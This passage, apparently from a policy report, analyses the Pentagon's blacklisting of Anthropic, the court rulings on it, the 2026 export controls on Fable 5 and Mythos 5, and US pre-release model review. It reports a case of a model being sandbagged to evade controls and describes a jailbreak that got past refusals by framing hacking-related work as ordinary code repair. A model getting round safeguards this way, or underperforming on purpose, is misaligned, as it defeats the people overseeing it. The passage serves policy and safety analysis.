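The claims that the model is essential and that it is risky are easier to reconcile if the danger comes from dependence, since an army that relies heavily on one supplier has the most to lose if that supplier withholds its product. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, takes roughly this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage.

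Endrias and Rozenshtein concede that a vendor like Anthropic can be a single point of failure. (Rozenshtein later filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic.) But the Pentagon could have ended its dependence by letting the contract lapse and buying from a competitor. That dependence is a poor reason to forbid a defence contractor to use Claude in work that has nothing to do with the military.

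### The two rulings

On 27 August Judge Lin threw out the designation made under section 3252 and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation made under section 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which National Law Review summarises.

| Question | California district court | D.C. Circuit majority |
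|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes, and openly stated contract terms don't show one | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term |
| Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first? | Yes, since officials showed no urgency | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
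| Did officials properly rule out milder measures? | No sign that they considered any | Yes, the secretary could choose a "clean break" |
| What happens now? | The designation and the wider bans are void | Anthropic stays out of Pentagon work |

The government's argument about reliability changed as the cases went on. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that once a model is running on Pentagon systems, the company can't read the prompts, change the model or switch it off, and that a new version goes in only after the Pentagon has tested and approved it. The government offered no rebuttal and dropped the claim.

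The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly train limits into a future version of its model before delivering it, and that testing might miss them. According to Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*, Anthropic called this a designation "in search of a justification".

Judge Lin thought the new argument would apply to almost any software supplier. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, which left only its distrust of Anthropic, which she attributed to the company's public statements.

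The D.C. Circuit majority found the fear reasonable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the judges relied on Anthropic's admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, according to a passage quoted in Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

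Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word must mean something hostile because it appears beside "sabotage" and "maliciously". The majority read it neutrally, as arranging, operating or controlling something skilfully, and held that training a model to refuse tasks qualifies. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition depends on the company's actions, not its motives.

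Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. In her view, Congress was worried about "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", a line quoted in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in the case. She wrote that the law doesn't reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as reported in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that the majority's reading would let officials blacklist any contractor whose lawful terms they disliked. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether that would include a cloud provider that says it will cut off service if the government doesn't pay its bills.

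The rulings are compatible as interpretations of two differently worded laws, and the D.C. judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California result. But the rulings conflict on the Pentagon's motive. The D.C. majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal, and that the Pentagon acted only after the company refused its terms. Judge Lin noted that Anthropic's restrictions had also existed for years without reprisal, and that Hegseth first threatened a designation after the dispute became public. Michael's memo supports both accounts. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

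Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but other agencies may use Claude.

### What rivals did, and what it cost

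OpenAI announced its agreement to supply classified systems the day after Hegseth's post. The agreement's three red lines ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, so on paper OpenAI had won at least as much as Anthropic had asked for. Endrias and Rozenshtein mention doubts that these limits amounted to much more than "all lawful use", because the published wording tied them to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change. OpenAI revised the agreement in early March, adding wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

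If the doubters are right, the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limits but not Anthropic's because it controls only OpenAI's. Amodei was harsher, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to The Information. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

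The worst of this didn't happen, partly because Judge Lin suspended the broadest measures on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation in April, describing the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm". That order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), cites some evidence that Anthropic had gained from its refusal. By September the majority could point to a reported valuation above $900 billion. Military Times reports that Anthropic still says the designation has cost it billions in lost business. The valuation doesn't show whether that is true, because a company growing this fast could lose that much and still be worth far more than before.

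A lab with a large private business could probably survive losing Pentagon contracts. Hegseth's ban on Pentagon contractors doing any business with Anthropic was a much bigger threat, because Amazon and Google, which supply the company's computing power, are Pentagon contractors. The government later conceded in court that no law authorised that part of his order. But Anthropic had to sue to get that concession, and a smaller lab might have given in first.

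### What other labs could learn from it

The D.C. Circuit treats training limits into a model as grounds for exclusion, so a lab that wants military customers now has a reason to train in fewer of them. Putting the limits in the contract instead may not help. According to Judge Lin, Anthropic's two exceptions existed only in its contract terms, and it could not technically enforce them on Pentagon systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say it was enough for the majority that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

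The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. In the known example, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial model refused some of their prompts. A separate government version with fewer restrictions avoids such refusals and lets the lab keep strict safeguards for everyone else, but Anthropic already had one, and it didn't prevent the designation. A separate version also makes a lab's public documents less informative, because the tests in a system card may have been run on a more cautious model than the one the military uses.

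A lab would probably not do better by hiding its limits. Anthropic's openness did not protect it in the D.C. Circuit, but the government's lawyers said they feared secret limits. A lab caught with them would look much more like the saboteur described in section 3252, and could lose under the law that Anthropic successfully fought.

A lab may be safer raising its concerns with officials in private and telling the public less. Michael counted Anthropic's press statements against it, and Judge Lin thought it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal with the company after punishing it in public. Her ruling protects a lab that speaks out, but it came six months after the punishment, and the temporary injunction came after one month. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told her that the government's actions would discourage open professional debate about AI's dangers.

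Raising doubts about a particular mission is even riskier. The Pentagon cited one executive's question to a vendor in its justification for the designation, even though Amodei had told officials that Anthropic had no objection. Staff at other labs may decide not to ask such questions. Their silence could hurt the military, because Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, and an engineer's question may be the first sign that a model is performing badly at a task nobody tested.

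This episode offers less support for the idea that state pressure makes labs build weaker models or hide what their models can do. The Pentagon wanted a capable Claude with fewer limits, and Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply it suggests that a very useful model attracts attempts to co-opt it. A lab could respond by making itself less useful. Anthropic did the opposite, announcing Mythos on 7 April, five weeks after the designation, having already briefed senior officials at several agencies about the model.

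## What happened after Anthropic told the government its model was dangerous?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was exceptionally good at breaking into software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times.

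Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public. It gave access to launch partners such as Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had anything comparable. It also discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* (2026) also reports briefings in Britain and a 244-page system card. Anthropic therefore gave the government and the public detailed information about a dangerous capability at the same time.

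Sixty-six days later, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals everywhere from using the model's successors without a licence.

### Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The order covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two newer versions of the same model with different safeguards, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, only Anthropic's security partners, the US government and approved biology researchers could use it.

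Some press reports confuse Mythos Preview with Mythos 5. For example, Kim (2026) writes in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* that officials considered export controls because Anthropic had given China-linked organizations early access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The complaint about early access was about Mythos Preview, and it arose before the other two models came out.

Some weeks before the June launch, Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, that it wanted to give access to Mythos Preview, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). One addition was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, according to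 Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom says there is no basis for linking it with China.

The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls at this point. Anthropic's side says the government asked it to cut off the telecoms firm, and that it did so quickly without needing a threat. Either way, the incident damaged Anthropic's standing with the security agencies. The Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

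### A launch that officials knew about

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that releasing a model like Mythos to everyone would need highly robust safeguards. It said it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. It released Fable 5 a week later, so anyone in government who had believed the earlier statement had some reason to be surprised.

Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch. Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had also spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

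Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to succeed, so it began keeping all customer traffic with these models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. VKTR reports that the rule covers customers who reach the models through other companies' platforms, and that Anthropic promised not to train its models on the data. The rule overrode contracts in which Anthropic had agreed to keep no data, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. Forrester warned business customers that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" were now closely related. Keeping the data also increased what the government could demand from Anthropic.

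Anthropic's side says it told the government several times about the planned launch, but the sources differ on how the government responded. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says officials did not object. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), published two days later, Anthropic says it had explicit approval. In the same article, an official complains that Anthropic failed to honour the 2 June executive order on testing models before release, although the government had not yet set up the testing process.

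### Ninety minutes

In the week of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan write that the White House learned of it almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's best models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

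Other accounts of Jassy's role conflict with this one. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz cites a Financial Times report that Jassy raised only broad concerns about frontier models, and a Wired report that he called Bessent after failing to reach Amodei.

Officials say they spent hours on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, use either model, whether in the United States or abroad.

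Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. The government seems to have intended this. On a call that evening, Amodei told Lutnick that the order meant Anthropic couldn't make the model available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal account that Mowshowitz quotes.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

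The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department the power to require licences for exports of technical information as well as goods. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which is known as a "deemed export".

New export controls usually go through public rulemaking, but the Commerce Department can also send a single company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement at once. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. They had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

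Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The first is a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It fits the order badly, because the order applied to foreigners of every nationality and Lutnick didn't explain what military-intelligence use he had in mind. The second is a clause in the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The department had never used that power, according to an expert cited in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

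A harder question is what the "export" consists of. Rozenshtein considers three candidates:

- The model's weights are the clearest case, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the problem.
- The model's answers might count if they contained information necessary to develop or use something already under control, such as hacking tools. That would justify controlling some answers, not all use.
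- Access to the running model is what the order actually restricted, and it has the weakest basis in law. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law didn't reach that far.

The government's best answer involves distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training a copy on the replies. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs do this. If distillation can reproduce a model's abilities, then giving someone access to the model might amount to handing over the technology. The Harvard essay compares this with finished computer programs. A skilled person can work out a program's source code from the finished version, but the rules still don't treat giving the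 program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By that logic, ordinary use of a model shouldn't count as an export just because someone could, with a lot of work, copy the model.

EFF, a digital rights group that fought export controls on encryption in the 1990s, also objects that such controls restrict free speech.

The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on 23 June, but Anthropic obeyed and negotiated. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic would probably have won on the law, but that suing would have ended any chance of a political settlement. If he is right, the government could rely on a legally doubtful power because Anthropic had more to lose from suing than from complying.

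### The government's case

The reason Lutnick gave in his letter was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Officials talked much more about the jailbreak.

On 13 June David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the barrier between the consumer model and the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Sacks said, but Amodei refused because he didn't think it was serious, and the government then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks argued that anything that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious by definition, especially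 for a company that had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. He denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute and said the government wanted Fable 5 back on sale once Anthropic fixed the flaw.

Sacks later also criticized Anthropic over its partner list. According to a podcast summary by Shortform (2026), he said Anthropic had extended access to about 50 companies without consulting officials.

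An administration official told Axios that Anthropic was singled out because other companies' models did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set". The official said any lab that reached that level would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first strengthen its own defences.

There is little evidence for the claim, which circulated at the time, that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, attributes this suspicion to one unnamed person, who didn't say which group it was or how it got in. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access when the two discussed the jailbreak. According to Mowshowitz, The Verge traced the story to confusion with an earlier incident.

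The other claim concerns a classified test. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that the head of the NSA had said Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Social media users turned this into a story about an AI hacking the NSA. Tom's Hardware reports that the journalist who had published the quotation then explained that it referred to an authorized exercise in which Mythos worked alongside other tools. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* reports that an unnamed official told the Associated Press the model had merely found vulnerabilities within hours. Finding a vulnerability is very different from breaking in, and the public can't check either account.

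### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded that the jailbreak gave people nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the night of the order, the company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over something so small would essentially stop every lab from releasing new ones.

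Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it outright to look for security problems, but it helped when they presented the work as ordinary repair. Moussouris didn't consider this a jailbreak, because people who defend computer systems need that help every day. She thought any attempt to prevent it would make the model worse at defence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, although most of them had not seen the report.

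Anthropic later published its own comparison in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's older model Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. The company also disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which was not in its first statement. Every other model the company tried could write the same code, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

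These results come from a company defending its product. But Moussouris, who also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, described the report similarly, and Mowshowitz had not seen anyone say she was wrong.

Even if all this is accurate, it doesn't fully answer the government, because a trick that produced harmless results in Amazon's test might produce dangerous ones on a harder target. Mowshowitz considers a comparison with a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers. The cage has failed even though the bear has done no harm. Anthropic responds that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a buffer around the dangerous ones, and that this jailbreak unlocked only requests in that buffer.

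To settle the point, Mowshowitz proposed testing whether someone using the jailbreak could get Fable 5 to exploit a real, unrepaired flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models can't. Officials would have learned far more from that test than from a demonstration on planted flaws.

The two sides were also applying different standards. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes controls based on incremental risk, meaning what a model adds to the tools attackers already have, from controls based on whether it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic argued from incremental risk. Under the second standard, it doesn't matter that Haiku 4.5 can do the same. Hoefer points out that this broader standard is much easier for officials to apply, because they don't need to know what every other model can do.

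### The price of getting Fable 5 back

The government relented in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects forbidden requests, to catch the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Before the order, Anthropic had said such fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions. It has not said how much that share has increased.

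State pressure therefore made a released product slightly less capable in one area, though the underlying model was unchanged. Programmers trying to fix their own code lost the most, as Moussouris had predicted. It isn't clear that the change improved safety. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that account is fair, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that had alarmed the White House.

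Anthropic also promised government testers expanded early access to future models, and their safeguards, when those models advance the frontier in an area that matters for national security. Its staff will work alongside the testers. The company said it would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, show them its reports on attackers before publication, and set aside staff and computing power for government research. Some of this continued nearly two years of joint testing, but much of it was new. In this case the pressure increased what the state learns, which is consistent with a ratchet effect where one disclosure leads to larger ones next time.

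Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two measures and high on ease of finding, since it soon became famous. Such a scale would have let both sides argue more precisely on 12 June, but a lab that helps write it has an interest in which jailbreaks count as minor.

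Foreign users had no say in the settlement. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the European Union secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days. Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one, although UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the same government was loosening controls on chip sales to China.

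### What did the government punish?

Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by talking so much about danger. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, who blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" and wrote, "One reaps what one sows." Two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing and for government power to block dangerous models. Sacks did use Anthropic's warnings against it, and officials learned of the extra partners from Anthropic.

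Officials had known since April what Mythos Preview could do, and they still approved 111 organizations to use it. Before the June launch, they had one telecoms company's access cut off because they suspected it of ties to China. Relations with Anthropic had seemed to be improving until then. News from Amazon set off the order, and Amazon could have tested Fable 5 even if Anthropic had disclosed nothing. The April disclosure probably mattered indirectly, because officials who had heard for two months that Mythos was dangerous were likely to take any report of a jailbreak seriously.

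The model's capability explains more, including the NSA's interest before the jailbreak and the official's remark about the bar that Mythos had set. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration, but it also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol later in June, reportedly at the government's request. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because the government lifted the controls without any change to the underlying model. It even let the less guarded Mythos 5 return first, though only to American organizations. Officials seem to have cared more about who could use the model than about whether it existed.

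The officials' explanation is that Anthropic refused to act. One source told Axios that if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". Another said Anthropic's initial position was that it would do nothing. The source close to Anthropic denies that it refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts may be partly true. The new classifier became ready only over the next two and a half weeks, so nobody could have fixed the problem in 90 minutes, and Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model. It kept selling the model while it argued. Mowshowitz thought the government's technical claims were nonsense but still believed Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down first and argued afterwards.

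The earlier quarrel over the partner list is more likely than a refusal to fix Fable 5 to be why the order also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately released Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards, so its users had little need of a jailbreak.

The influence of the Pentagon dispute is the hardest to measure. Fortune (2026) observed that the administration had twice taken unprecedented action against Anthropic. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out of the Pentagon, and the government reportedly had no plans to control models with comparable hacking abilities. One official told Axios that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor" and that those who had wanted to give it a chance now felt betrayed. But Sacks and a White House official both denied that the dispute and the order were connected. The White House had led the easing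 of tensions after the dispute and approved the 111 partners, and it settled within three weeks. These actions make it unlikely that the government was set on destroying the company.

The evidence best fits the explanation that officials issued the order because a very capable model was on general sale and Anthropic would not withdraw it when they asked. Their distrust of Anthropic probably made them quicker to act. They did not punish disclosure, so the episode gives other labs only a weak reason to hide what their models can do. It gives them a stronger reason to be careful about who tests their safeguards, since a partner's report of a small failure led to Anthropic losing its best product for 18 days.

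Anthropic kept building such models and talking about them publicly. By October it had Mythos 5.1 and was inviting security professionals to apply for versions of its best models with fewer of the filters that block hacking requests.

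## How does the US government now examine models before release?

In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), President Trump invited labs to show the government their most capable models before outside customers get them. He signed the order ten days before the government imposed export controls on Fable 5, and gave the agencies 60 days to work out the details. They hadn't finished when the Fable 5 dispute began, so officials improvised for much of the summer.

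### What the order asks for

The review covers only a model's ability to break into computer systems. Several agencies must build a classified benchmark to test this ability. The NSA director consults other officials and then decides which models are "covered frontier models". The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab is not guaranteed to see its own result.

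A lab that takes part goes through three steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as covered.
2. If so, it gives agencies access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
3. It works with the government to choose those partners.

The order places the 30 days before trusted partners get the model, and the public gets it later, so the full delay before public release can be longer than 30 days. The NPR report *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (Prairie Public, 2026) instead describes the 30 days as a wait before public release.

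The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Two general clauses at the end of the order weaken that assurance. One preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department can still put export controls on a model that has been through the review. The other states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a lab couldn't rely on it to sue an agency that kept a model for 60 days.

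Industry had weakened the plan before Trump signed it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made the review mandatory. A May draft made the review voluntary but allowed 90 days for it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony for that draft, then cancelled after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" on America's lead over China.

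Sacks welcomed the final version. In a post quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because labs could run the review alongside their other preparations and release on time. He also wrote that the framework would apply only to a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, not to every new version of a model. But the order mentions only a threshold, not a step-change, and once one model has passed a fixed threshold, its successors will normally pass it too.

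### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had a new model ready two weeks after Anthropic switched off Fable 5. Hadas Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small number of government-approved partners. Her source said OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

OpenAI agreed. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, announced a preview for a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", without saying how many there were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff, obtained by The Information, that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The public wording suggests that OpenAI only told officials who the partners were, but the memo suggests that it needed the government's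 permission for each one.

OpenAI complied with the arrangement but wrote that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer systems. It accepted the limits as the best way to reach a general release within weeks.

This was also the first test of Dylan Patel's suggestion that OpenAI should sandbag its next model to escape export controls. OpenAI did nearly the opposite, showing officials what Sol could do before the launch and telling the public that it was the company's most capable model yet for cybersecurity. OpenAI reported that, on one test of exploiting software flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. The company also published a system card.

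OpenAI did stress the model's limits. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working attack by itself under the test conditions. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A lab that feared controls would want to publish that finding, but so would a lab that was reporting its tests accurately. Two weeks was also too short for OpenAI to have trained a weaker model in response to the order on Anthropic, so Sol offers evidence about whether labs conceal capabilities but little evidence about whether they build weaker models.

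### Who chooses the trusted partners?

Before the summer, labs decided who received a restricted model. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the White House had taken over this decision for future models.

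A White House official denied that the government approves or rejects model releases, according to reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of a CNBC report. The official said that all cooperation is voluntary and that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models.

Later versions of the story made stronger claims than the original. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, wrote that the Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists now required government approval. In the Greek account, CNBC's sources said only that the new arrangements could give the White House a decisive role. The official's denial is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo, unless "approving" a customer meant only not objecting. That distinction might make little practical difference to a lab, since few companies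 would give a customer a model after the White House had objected.

The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. It did not disclose the document, the tests or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Businesses that wanted early access also lacked clear information. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership of the trusted partner programme as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America.

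Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in June that if officials had a say over partners, they could use it against companies in conflict with the administration. Nobody outside the government can check whether that has happened, because neither the criteria nor the list is public.

### The case for letting America look first

Officials have a serious reason to want early access to models, the same one Anthropic gave for Project Glasswing. Defenders who get a model first have a chance to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them, so early access matters most for the models that are best at hacking.

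Alongside the review, the order told agencies to strengthen their own networks within 30 days and to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of essential services share the flaws they find. The administration launched it in July and called it Gold Eagle. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that the clearinghouse includes developers of open-source models and is partly meant to stop companies from duplicating each other's searches for flaws.

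For the same reason, the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked labs in September to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partner countries received the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the official as adding that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

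Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organizations. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, enikos.gr's Greek version of the Politico story, adds that Anthropic was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners as soon as possible. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

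On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request and that labs could again give Britain early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The White House and the two labs did not immediately comment.

The US government had a weaker case for getting models before UK AISI than for getting them before customers. Keeping a model from UK AISI makes American networks safer only if British testers might leak or misuse it, and officials offered no public evidence of either risk. The delay also postpones work that benefits Americans, because a British tester who finds a hole in a model's safeguards helps protect everyone the model could be used against.

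The government could also use a month of exclusive access to a model for spying. The NSA spies on foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and it could exploit unrepaired flaws that the model finds. The order allows restrictions on how agencies use a lab's model, but any such terms would be in the unpublished framework.

### The accord and the task force

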